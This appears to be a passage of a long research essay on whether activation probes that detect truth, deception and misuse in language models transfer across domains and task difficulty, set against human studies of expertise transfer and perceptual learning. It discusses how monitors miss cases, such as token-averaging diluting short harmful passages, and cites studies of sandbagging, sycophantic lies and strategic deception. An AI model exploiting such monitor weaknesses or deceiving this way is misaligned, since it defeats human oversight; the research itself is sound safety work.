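# Whether safety-relevant representations in AI models stay general or split by domain as tasks get harder

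## The question and the terms it needs

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, which can hold information that never appears in the text it writes. Researchers train small classifiers on these numbers to detect false statements, deception or attempts at misuse. Google already uses such classifiers to catch cyber-attack requests in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The training examples are mostly short and simple, but models now often do long, hard tasks in many fields. The question is whether the internal signals that a classifier detects in easy material stay the same in hard material or split into separate signals for different fields.

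Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", labelled each one true or false, and trained classifiers on the numbers that Meta's Llama-2 models computed while processing them. They kept the statements simple so that the models would almost certainly have learned the facts, and they excluded deception from their definition of truth. The classifiers detected more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for such experiments, compares them with a control that uses only word patterns. On negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the control scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while classifiers trained on city statements and their negations had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99.

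The same detector might monitor a model that spends hours reconciling a company's accounts, or analysing laboratory results and drafting the paper. It may have to classify a statement such as "the restatement leaves operating margin unchanged", which is unlike anything it was trained on. Whether that statement is true depends on dozens of earlier steps, some of which the model may have got wrong and some of which it may be concealing.

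### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model common in these experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector w in that space. The sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the coordinates measures how far an activation h extends along the direction. If this sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones, the direction encodes truth.

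A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one such direction. It computes the sum and converts it into a probability. Training the probe means finding w. The quickest way is to average the activations for true and false statements separately, then subtract one average from the other. Logistic regression, which is more common, adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels.

The two methods can disagree. If some other property varies in the training data and its direction overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. This improves classification of the training data but moves w off the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark compared the methods by adding each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary while the model was classifying them. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements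 true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found by simple averaging on the city data scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. The two directions classified those same statements about equally well. A good probe score therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the probe has found the direction the model computes with.

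A monitor is a detector that flags deception, misuse or error while a model is in use. Probes need little extra computation as monitors because the model has already computed the activations they read. The best probe that Kramár and colleagues tried performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Whoever runs the monitor sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a block or a review. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

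Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0; a score well under 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can make monitors look somewhat better than they are. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that act through software tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allows them on 1%. When a probe is applied to new material, a small drop in AUROC may therefore hide a much larger drop in the share of cases it catches at the threshold a company would use.

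### The argument in five premises

A domain is a body of material with its own subject matter, such as law or arithmetic. The worry about monitors starts from an analogy with people and runs through five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Human skill becomes bound to its domain as it deepens.
2. Representations inside language models do the same.
3. The signals for truth, deception and harm split along with everything else.
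4. Developers train monitors on easy data, or on data from one domain.
5. So the monitors fail on hard work.

Each of these needs its own evidence. Studies of human experts are evidence only about human skill. Even if chess masters' skill turns out to be narrow, a neural network might be organised differently. Safety signals could also stay general while the rest of a model specialises. Interpretability researchers do see broad features split into narrower ones, but a model could handle contract law and organic chemistry with largely separate features and still use a single direction for "this is false".

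Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detector can generalise only if some consistent mechanism is active whenever the model deceives. They treat whether such a mechanism exists as an empirical question, but by default they expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to run on separate mechanisms. The most direct support for the view that representations of truth split by domain comes from Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025). They report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the truth directions for different tasks were roughly at right angles, and that probes generally failed to transfer to new tasks.

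The answer may also differ between safety properties, so the question has to be asked separately for each one. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on one kind of conversation and scored them on other kinds. On real samples, the median AUROC was 0.87 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for replies that follow the user's instruction.

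The best documented part of the argument is that monitors are trained on easy data. This happens because people can reliably label only what they can check, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, while a monitor would be most useful on material they can't check. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material, which they believe to be the largest and most diverse collection of its kind. They still describe nearly all of it as simple or unrealistic compared with the deployment of leading models.

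Yet the probes they trained on it reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden task over many steps, so easy training data doesn't guarantee failure. Monitors can also fail for reasons other than splitting by domain. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though all the prompts concerned cyber-attacks. Part of the problem was that the probes averaged their scores over tokens, and a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average for a very long prompt. Using the highest score instead helped. In strategic deception, a model tries to create a false belief to get something. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test a detector for it properly, because the field lacks examples that are certain to be strategic deception rather than role-play or reflex.

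### What "harder" can mean

The argument also shifts between three meanings of "harder". When a person deepens a skill, the same solver is trained further. In the accounting case, the monitor has trouble with demanding items. Comparisons of small models with large ones involve a more capable solver.

Educational testing has a standard way of keeping items and solvers apart. In the simplest form of item response theory, the chance that a solver gets an item right is

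P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the solver's ability and β the item's difficulty; when the two are equal, the chance is one half. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted this formula to the answers of thousands of language models on six datasets. The difficulties that came out had little to do with human ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49. On the more advanced MATH dataset the correlation was −0.08. Whether a probe "fails on hard items" can thus depend on whose difficulty the experimenters measured.

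The meanings need to be kept separate because the evidence is mixed. A more capable model can have more unified signals. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, but shared in the 70-billion-parameter version. Further training of the same model can make its signals less unified. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false claims and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the version trained further as a chat assistant. Neither finding is about more demanding items.

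The accounting case changes subject, difficulty, length and format all at once, so a failure there could have any of four causes. To separate the effects of domain and difficulty, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed. The transfer gap is a detector's average performance within its training domain minus its average performance in other domains. If signals split by domain as work gets harder, this gap should widen from easy items to hard ones. A gap that stays the same at every difficulty would be an effect of domain alone. If performance falls by the same amount inside and outside the training domain, difficulty alone explains the drop.

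### Three explanations for a probe that fails on hard items

If a probe trained on easy items fails on hard ones, the model may not compute the property on the hard items, in which case no probe will work on them. Training a second probe on the hard items can test this.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran this control in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured difficulty by the number of steps needed to check a statement and kept the subject, the location of cities, fixed. A probe trained on statements that count over two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that count over five. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so the signal was there and the easier training data had failed to lead to it. Arithmetic turned out differently. On equations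 with three operations, under a prompt asking whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59. At the layer and token they probed there was almost nothing for a linear probe to find, and no choice of easier training data would have rescued a monitor. (A signal elsewhere in the network, or one that no straight direction captures, remains possible.)

When the signal does exist, the easy-trained probe may have missed a shared direction, meaning one that encodes the same property in many domains. Training data from a single source contains many cues that happen to correlate with the label, and a probe will use them. Yoo and Skapars (2026) document a case of this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, though there the type of deception changes rather than the difficulty. A probe trained on role-played deception scored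 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, while a probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, kept about 14 of them, and trained a new probe on role-play alone. It scored 0.832 on sandbagging. Because they used sandbagging labels to choose the 14, the result doesn't show how to build a monitor without sandbagging data. But it does show that a direction fitted to role-play can work on sandbagging, despite the first probe's failure.

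The remaining possibility, and the one behind the worry, is that domain-bound directions have replaced the shared one. Each of these encodes the property in one domain and carries no information about it elsewhere. The control here is a probe trained on hard items from several domains and tested on a domain left out of training. The held-out domain is essential because a probe trained on law, chemistry and accounting could add up three domain-bound directions and do well in all three fields without any shared direction, but the sum would carry no information about the property in a fourth field. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains jointly, and it did well even on the sycophantic lies that single-domain probes had missed. However, every domain in that test was also in the training data, so the result can't settle how the probe would do on a new one.

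In idealised form, the two controls separate the explanations like this:

| State of the model on hard items | Probe trained on the hard items | Multi-domain probe on a held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Property not computed | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| Shared direction exists, but the easy-trained probe missed it | high | high |
| Only domain-bound directions | high | near 0.5 |

Real scores will fall in between, and a low score on the held-out domain can also mean that the training covered too few domains to isolate the shared direction. The shared direction can be called "replaced" only if the same held-out test succeeds on easy items, since otherwise the directions may have been separate from the start.

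## How far expert skill transfers in people

The argument about monitors starts from the premise that human skill becomes more specific to its domain as it increases. The weaker part of this premise is that experts do better in their own field than outside it. The stronger part is that this gap grows with skill, so that a chess grandmaster's ability transfers to other work less well than a club player's. Psychologists have gathered evidence on the weaker claim for more than a century, but few have tested the stronger one directly.

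Schools once required Latin and mathematics partly because educators believed these subjects strengthened reasoning and memory in general. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth disputed this. According to their common-elements theory, practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share components. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a pianist, who can use music theory to understand a violin concerto but couldn't play it without a great deal of extra training.

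The theory doesn't specify how big the components are. If one of them were "logical reasoning", studying Latin might still help with algebra. Research on chess suggested that many components are very small.

### Chunks

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, an intermediate player and a beginner for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed far more pieces correctly than the others. The advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were scattered at random, so it didn't come from a better memory in general.

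Chase and Simon explained the result with what they called chunks, which are groups of pieces that often occur together in masters' games, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but for a master each item can be a whole chunk. Recognising a chunk may also help a player choose a move by reminding them what tends to work in similar positions. Masters acquire tens of thousands of chunks through practice and study.

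If chess skill consists largely of stored patterns of pieces, it should be of little use elsewhere, since those patterns don't appear in contracts or X-rays. Gobet and colleagues cite findings that fit this prediction. Chess players' perceptual skill doesn't extend to remembering shapes, and their planning skill doesn't carry over to the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning.

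Chess masters still have a small advantage in recalling random positions. Chunk theory predicts this, because a few familiar groups of pieces will still occur by chance after shuffling. A theory in which experts remember only large structures, such as a whole opening, predicts no advantage, because shuffling destroys those structures. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples with 903 participants, who had tried to remember shuffled chess positions, scrambled lines of computer code, random notes and similar material from their own fields. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of weak results to stay unpublished.

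The correlation was highest for music, at 0.69. Sala and Gobet suspect that the musical material was less random than the rest. Some experiments used only five notes with nine possible positions each, which allows far fewer arrangements than 20 or more chess pieces on 64 squares. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested 36 chess players with a stricter shuffle that randomised which pieces appeared as well as where they were placed. The stronger players still remembered more.

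In these experiments, experts' skill declines gradually as the material becomes less like what they have practised on. However, the experiments only tested chess players looking at chess pieces, so they provide no direct evidence about work in other fields.

### Training in chess, music and working memory

Far transfer occurs when training in one field improves performance in a loosely related one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarises a meta-analysis in which chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. But people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up chess and persist with it. To find out whether chess itself helps, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others.

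Sala and Gobet pooled experiments of this kind on children and young adolescents. Some participants had taken chess or music lessons, and others had practised tasks that exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The outcomes were school results and general cognitive skills.

The results depended heavily on what the comparison group did. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual. Those in an active control group do some other new activity, so that excitement and the expectation of improving affect them as well as the trained children. The effects below are differences between trained children and controls, measured in standard deviations.

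| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Compared with active controls, music and working-memory training had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Chess has the largest effect in the first column, but only one chess study had an active control group. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls, as the common-elements theory predicts. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs and that funders should consider no longer paying for research on it.

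Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, objected to the treatment of music. They reanalysed a larger meta-analysis of 254 effect sizes from 54 studies, in which Sala and Gobet (2020) had estimated the effect of music lessons at 0.184 overall and 0.056 against active controls. Bigand and Tillmann found that some of the active controls had practised the skill that the final test measured. For instance, children in one group learned music while the controls practised speech sounds, and then both groups took a test on speech sounds. An effect of zero in such a study means only that music lessons helped as much as direct practice.

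They removed 21 comparisons of this sort, then the studies that hadn't tested the children beforehand, and then seven unusually influential results. The effect rose to 0.234 and no longer depended significantly on the type of control group. The objection to the control groups seems right to me as a matter of design, and it doesn't depend on the later exclusions, since removing the 21 comparisons alone gave 0.208.

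 The dispute is over whether the effect is close to zero or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small either way.

These experiments also test for broader transfer than the argument about monitors requires, because they measure whether lessons in one activity improve performance in a different one. A truth probe trained on geography and applied to law is still classifying statements as true or false. The closest human parallel is an expert who makes a familiar kind of judgement about unfamiliar material.

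### Forensic examiners outside their own discipline

Forensic examiners compare two faces, two fingerprints or two fired cartridge cases and decide whether they come from the same source. The judgement is the same in all three disciplines, and only the material differs. *Jack of all trades, master of one* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) used these disciplines to test whether expertise transfers. The study recruited 85 examiners (13 for faces, 42 for fingerprints and 30 for firearms) and 93 novices. Everyone compared 40 pairs of each material, plus 40 pairs of prints from invented stamping tools that were new to all of them. Half the pairs matched.

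Growns and colleagues scored performance as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of matching pairs that a person calls "same", F is the share of non-matching pairs that the person also calls "same", and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0. Someone who says "same" to 84% of matching pairs and 16% of non-matching ones scores about 2. The average scores were:

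| Material | Novices | Face examiners | Fingerprint examiners | Firearms examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | **2.19** | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 2.20 | **2.91** | 1.34 |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 | 3.23 | 3.14 | **3.39** |
| Invented objects | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

The bold figures are for examiners working in their own discipline, who scored highest on every professional task. Examiners from other disciplines, taken together, beat the novices on each of these tasks. They averaged 1.60 on fingerprints, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87 under the usual normal-curve assumptions, compared with 0.98 for fingerprint examiners and 0.61 for novices. Examiners from other disciplines had about half of the specialists' advantage over novices on faces and fingerprints, and almost four-fifths of it on cartridge cases.

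The specialists' lead over the outsiders was large only for fingerprints. For faces and cartridge cases, it was small and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.032 and 0.047), and the result for faces is based on 13 specialists.

The table also shows why comparing people's raw scores inside and outside their specialty can mislead. Face examiners scored 2.19 on faces and an average of 2.72 on the other two professional tasks, so their transfer gap is negative. The cartridge test was easier for everyone, including novices, so this gap doesn't mean that face examiners are better at cartridge cases than at faces. Comparing them with specialists on the same test avoids this problem. For probes, the equivalent is a comparison with a second probe trained on the new domain.

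It is unclear why the examiners did well outside their discipline. They may have learned ways of looking that work on many kinds of pattern, or people with a good eye may be more likely to enter the profession. Motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the examiners reported being less motivated than the novices. Their advantage didn't extend to all visual tasks, since they were not statistically significantly better than the novices at learning how often visual features occurred.

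Growns and colleagues then asked whether the best examiners within their own discipline were also the best outside it. The correlation was practically zero (−0.09). Scores outside the discipline did correlate with scores on the invented objects, at 0.30. At first sight this suggests that people have a general ability to compare patterns and a specialist skill unrelated to it.

The evidence for that reading is weak. With 85 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.09 runs from about −0.30 to 0.13, so a modest positive correlation remains possible. In a Bayesian analysis, Growns and colleagues found the data only about three times as likely with no correlation as with one, which they class as anecdotal evidence.

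They suggest that a narrow range of scores may have hidden a relationship. Training can bring everyone in a profession up to a similar level, and when people differ little on a measure, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. The spread of scores supports this for two disciplines. Face examiners' scores on faces had a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.67 for novices, and firearms examiners showed a similar narrowing on cartridge cases. But fingerprint examiners, who made up half the sample, varied about as much on fingerprints as novices did (standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.62).

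Combining the disciplines may also have lowered the correlation. Of the groups, face examiners had the smallest advantage over novices on their own material and the largest on material from other disciplines. Such a difference between groups lowers the overall correlation, even if the best examiners within each discipline are also the best outside it.

Growns and colleagues planned to recruit 50 examiners in each of three disciplines but fell short in all three, so they replaced their planned analysis with an exploratory one that grouped all outsiders together. That grouping is unlikely to explain the sizeable advantage of outsiders over novices on fingerprints, but the near-zero correlation is much less reliable.

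Expert skill doesn't always transfer to other fields. In *Collaboration Expertise in Medicine*, Kiesewetter, Fischer and Fischer (2016) showed pictures and videos of teamwork to 20 medical professionals with long experience of collaborating and to 20 novices. The experts remembered more about the teamwork than the novices did when the scenes were medical, but not when they came from another field. However, there were eight medical scenes and only two from the other field, which made a difference harder to detect there. Memory for scenes of teamwork is also only an indirect measure of skill at it.

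### Specialists and abstract knowledge

Even within a single field, experts can perform much worse outside their speciality. Chess players tend to study particular openings, the first moves of a game, which shape the positions that follow. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recruited players who specialised in one of two openings, from candidate masters up to grandmasters, and gave them positions to remember and problems to solve. Some positions came from a player's own opening, some from the other one, and some were hard to assign to any opening.

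With one exception, every player did best on positions from the opening they specialised in. On these positions, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger did outside their own speciality. They also considered fewer moves within their speciality than outside it, but looked further ahead.

A grandmaster who loses one standard deviation of skill is still a very strong player. Gobet and colleagues report a similar pattern in medicine, political science and the design of experiments, where experts who lack specialised knowledge of a problem fall back on general methods. In these cases, specialised knowledge seems to add to general competence rather than replace it.

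Some expert knowledge is also more abstract than a store of patterns. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked experts and novices to sort physics problems into groups. Novices tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. A person who sees problems this way can apply what they know about springs to a falling weight, although the two look different.

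An expert's categories can cover more varied material than a novice's, so expertise is not simply narrow. But the sorting study shows this breadth only within physics, and recognising a conservation law doesn't help someone read a contract. Knowledge can therefore be abstract and still transfer poorly to distant fields.

Researchers study adaptive expertise to learn when experts can cope with a change in the problem. Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the term in the 1980s to contrast routine experts, who are quick and accurate with familiar tasks, with adaptive experts, who understand why their methods work and can devise new ones. Familiar methods can hinder experts. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players problems that had a well-known solution and a better but less familiar one. The well-known solution often kept even experts from finding the better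 one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

The effect was smaller in stronger players, though. If deeper skill made people more rigid, the strongest should have suffered most.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Intelligence research offers much larger samples for testing whether abilities separate as they grow. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this shared variation with a general factor, g. In 1927 Charles Spearman suggested that g might matter less among abler people. He compared the effect to a steam engine, which doesn't go twice as fast on twice the coal. He was tentative about the idea, but later researchers named it Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it holds, test scores should correlate less strongly among abler people, whose strengths would be more specialised.

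The usual test splits people into high and low scorers on one test, then looks at how far the remaining tests vary together. Researchers measure this by the share of variance that a single component can account for. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Ian Deary and colleagues published one of the larger studies in 1996, on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who had taken eight tests. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) gives the figures. When the children were split by verbal reasoning, one component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in the other seven tests among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. By the formula, the average correlation fell from roughly 0.34 to 0.26. The percentages were 46.2% and 40.9% when the children were split by numerical ability, and 52.9% and 46.2% when they were split by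 spatial ability. All three differences are in the direction Spearman described, but most of the general factor remains among high scorers.

Other samples show a weaker effect. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) analysed thousands of British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. They split each pair of twins between two samples and compared low-ability and high-ability groups in both. At seven, one component accounted for about 46% of the variance in the low group and 41% to 42% in the high group. At nine and ten, the low group still had the higher figure in every comparison, but the gap ranged from less than half a percentage point to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. Arden and Plomin also cite a null result from two samples of more than 25,000 Danish conscripts each, but note that a review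 of about a century of research found that the evidence on balance favoured the law.

A more basic problem is that the method can produce the pattern even when the law is false. Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people whose true abilities were equally interrelated at every level, then lowered each person's scores by an amount that varied from person to person, to represent illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. A child with a fever does badly on every test, and so is likely to end up among the low scorers. In a group with many such children, scores on different tests will rise and fall together. This made g look stronger at the low end of the simulation however the disturbances were distributed, and the effect disappeared when there were none.

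Newer methods examine the shape of the distribution of g and whether scores depart further from what g predicts as g rises, without splitting people into groups. In simulations that again had no true effect, where a few people had very bad days and most had nearly normal ones, the results met all of the newer criteria in 81% of runs. Sorjonen and Melin don't conclude that every positive finding is false, and they note that the "disturbance" might be a real weakness in some general mental process, in which case the law would describe something genuine.

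Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, found a related difficulty in real data on intelligence, reaction times, decathlon results and incomes. When people with higher average scores also had more uneven scores, one of the newer criteria was more likely to be met and another was less likely. This makes it hard for any dataset to meet both, so a failure to find the law by these methods is also hard to interpret.

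Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, regard the support for Spearman's law as fairly consistent, but they separate it from the question of what happens as children learn. They used data on 17,979 American children who took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. In simplified form, their model treats each score as

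score = a × g + b × s + error,

where s is an ability specific to one domain, and a and b, the loadings, give the weight of each ability. If learning replaced general ability with specialised ability, b should rise while a falls. Bardach and colleagues found that most of the domain-specific loadings rose with time, while the loadings on g stayed about the same. The children's abilities became more specialised without becoming less general.

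This factor-model result is a counterexample to the idea that specialisation must weaken something shared. But factor models describe differences between people. They don't show whether one child uses the same mental process for mathematics and science, or measure how well a skill transfers.

### Does transfer shrink with experience?

*Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) tested the stronger claim more directly, with players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. The paper set out two opposing predictions. A change in conditions should hurt experts more than novices if experts become finely adapted to one set of conditions, but less if experts are better at recognising what the old and new conditions have in common.

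The study used game recordings from 107 players, ranging from the lowest league to professional standard. The performance measure was how quickly players acted after moving their view to a new part of the map, converted into a scale of leagues. In March 2013, an expansion added seven new kinds of unit and made many old strategies less effective. Among the 32 players with enough games before and after the expansion, performance didn't drop measurably, and experience made no detectable difference.

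Switching "race", the army a player commands, is a bigger change because each race has its own units, buildings and ways of producing them. Eighteen players had done this often enough to study. They performed about a quarter of a league worse on average after switching, but this drop shrank by 0.12 leagues for every 1,000 games of experience, so more experienced players transferred their skill slightly better. This advantage disappeared when Thompson and colleagues counted only one-against-one games as experience.

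The measure is also somewhat biased towards showing transfer. Quick reactions and familiarity with the controls remain useful after a change of race, but knowledge of good strategies may not, and the measure captures little of that knowledge. Transfer still had limits, as years of experience with the original StarCraft didn't significantly predict how well 93 players did in their first games of the sequel.

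The first premise therefore has good support only in its weaker form. Experts perform best in their own field, sometimes by a wide margin, and often keep part of their advantage in neighbouring fields. The evidence that they keep less of it as they become more skilled is much weaker, and the most direct tests, in chess and StarCraft, slightly favour the opposite conclusion. These studies also compare people of different skill levels, and none of them tests people on both easy and hard items in both familiar and unfamiliar fields.

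## Training difficulty and self-monitoring in human experiments

Vision researchers have come closer to testing people on easy and hard items in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They study perceptual learning, which is improvement through practice at a simple visual task. This improvement often fails to transfer to what looks like the same task. A person who has learned to tell dots moving at 43° from dots moving at 47° may have to start again with 133° and 137°. Rotating the directions is a much smaller change than moving from geography to law, but experimenters can control it exactly and vary difficulty separately.

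### Finding the odd bar

In *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning* (1997), Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein reported that how far learning transfers depends on how hard the practice is. Observers had to detect whether one bar in an array of parallel bars had a different tilt. People do this without effort when they can take a long look, however many bars there are. To make the task difficult, the experimenters flashed the array briefly and then showed a mask, a second pattern that interrupts processing of the first.

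Ahissar and Hochstein (2004), in *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning*, describe four ways of making the task harder: shortening the interval between array and mask, bringing the odd bar's tilt closer to that of the others, making its position less predictable, or moving it further from the centre of gaze. Each change slowed learning and made it specific to the trained orientation, whereas after easy practice people also did better with bars at a new orientation. When people practised with a mixture of intervals, their improvement carried over to a new orientation at long intervals but not at short ones. Learning that was specific to an orientation was also specific to a position in the visual field.

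Ahissar and Hochstein base their explanation on the anatomy of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, each respond to a narrow range of orientations in a small part of the visual field. Cells in higher areas respond to shapes and objects across many orientations and positions. If practice changes only low-level cells, the improvement disappears when the bars are rotated, because the rotated bars activate cells that practice didn't affect. If practice changes high-level cells, the improvement remains because the same cells respond to the rotated bars.

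Ahissar and Hochstein inferred that people learn easy conditions at high levels of the visual system and hard conditions at low levels. High-level cells become general by combining signals from many positions, which blurs spatial detail. Hard conditions therefore require the sharper signals of low-level cells. Ahissar and Hochstein call this reverse hierarchy theory because learning begins at the top of the visual system and works back towards the input.

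The order in which people learned fits the theory. Even when easy and hard trials were mixed, observers improved on the easy ones first and began to improve on the hard ones only after substantial progress. People who saw only hard trials typically learned nothing. A single long look at the array was enough to start them learning, which Ahissar and Hochstein call the Eureka effect, but they still needed practice on the hard trials. Ivan Pavlov had seen something similar in a dog that received a reward after an ellipse but not after a circle. The dog learned to tell a nearly round ellipse from a circle only by starting with very elongated ones.

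If probes behaved like these observers, easy examples would be good training data for a monitor, and hard examples from one domain could make it narrower. But easy examples alone wouldn't be enough for hard cases.

The anatomical part of the theory has weaker support than the behavioural part. In trained monkeys, researchers found changes specific to orientation and position in V4, an intermediate visual area, while the changes in a higher area were not specific to orientation. In the primary visual cortex, one group found changes after training and another, using a similar task, found none. Ahissar and Hochstein think differences in the training explain these conflicting results. They also acknowledge that some cells in higher areas respond to small parts of the visual field, so specific learning could happen there too.

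### Transfer as faster relearning

A person who shows no transfer at first may still have learned something useful. Liu and Weinshall (2000), in *Mechanisms of generalization in perceptual learning*, tested this by continuing to train people after the switch. In each trial, observers saw two half-second displays of moving dots and judged whether the dots moved in the same direction in both. When the directions differed, they were 8° apart in the easy version and 4° apart in the hard one.

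Three people, including Liu, trained on the hard version until they stopped improving, then switched to a direction at right angles to the first. Their performance fell back to about where it had started. But two regained their former level in nine sessions instead of the original 20, and the third did so in four instead of seven. On average, they learned almost twice as fast as before.

The easy version produced direct transfer. Four people, including Weinshall, practised it in one direction, and their d′ (the measure of sensitivity used for the forensic examiners) rose by 0.79 in the eleven other directions. Seven people who skipped the training didn't improve. Three who watched the same dots but judged their brightness gained 0.21, so seeing the dots alone did not explain the full gain. With an intermediate difference of 6°, one person's skill transferred almost completely and another's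 about halfway. Liu and Weinshall suggest that direct transfer and faster relearning may be two ends of a continuum.

The samples are very small and include the authors themselves. Their main contribution to the question about monitors is a model in which learning does not change the visual signals. The model has a large, fixed set of measurements of the scene but can use only a few at once, and learning is a search for the most sensitive ones. In a conference version of the paper, Liu and Weinshall simulated this with 150 measurements, of which the model could use four.

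When 72 of the measurements were highly sensitive, the model quickly found four good ones after the direction changed, which looked like transfer. When only four were highly sensitive, it had to search again. The second search took half as long because the model had already learned to ignore half of the measurements, such as those of speed, which were useless for judging direction. The model reproduces both the specific learning and the faster relearning without any change in how it represents motion. Liu and Weinshall therefore argue that experiments of this kind can't identify where in the brain learning takes place.

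Fitting a probe also means searching through fixed measurements. A probe trained from scratch in a new domain gains nothing from earlier training, but researchers could use what they learned in earlier domains to limit the search to promising directions. Yoo and Skapars restricted their deception probe in a similar way, though they used labels from the new kind of deception to help do so.

### Difficulty of training or precision of the test

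A visual task can be "hard" because people often get it wrong or because it requires a fine distinction. A task can be hard in the first sense only, since even a large difference in tilt is hard to see in a faint picture. Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2009) argue in *Task Precision at Transfer Determines Specificity of Perceptual Learning* that transfer depends more on precision, meaning how similar the things are that a person has to tell apart, than on how often people make mistakes. In their experiments on orientation, practice transferred when the new task required only coarse distinctions but not when it required fine ones, regardless of how precise the original practice was.

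Liu and Weinshall's experiments with a single level of difficulty couldn't have shown this, because only the direction changed. People who had practised with 8° differences took a test with 8° differences, and likewise for 4°. The two accounts agree about such cases. In simplified form, they predict the following for a test at a new orientation:

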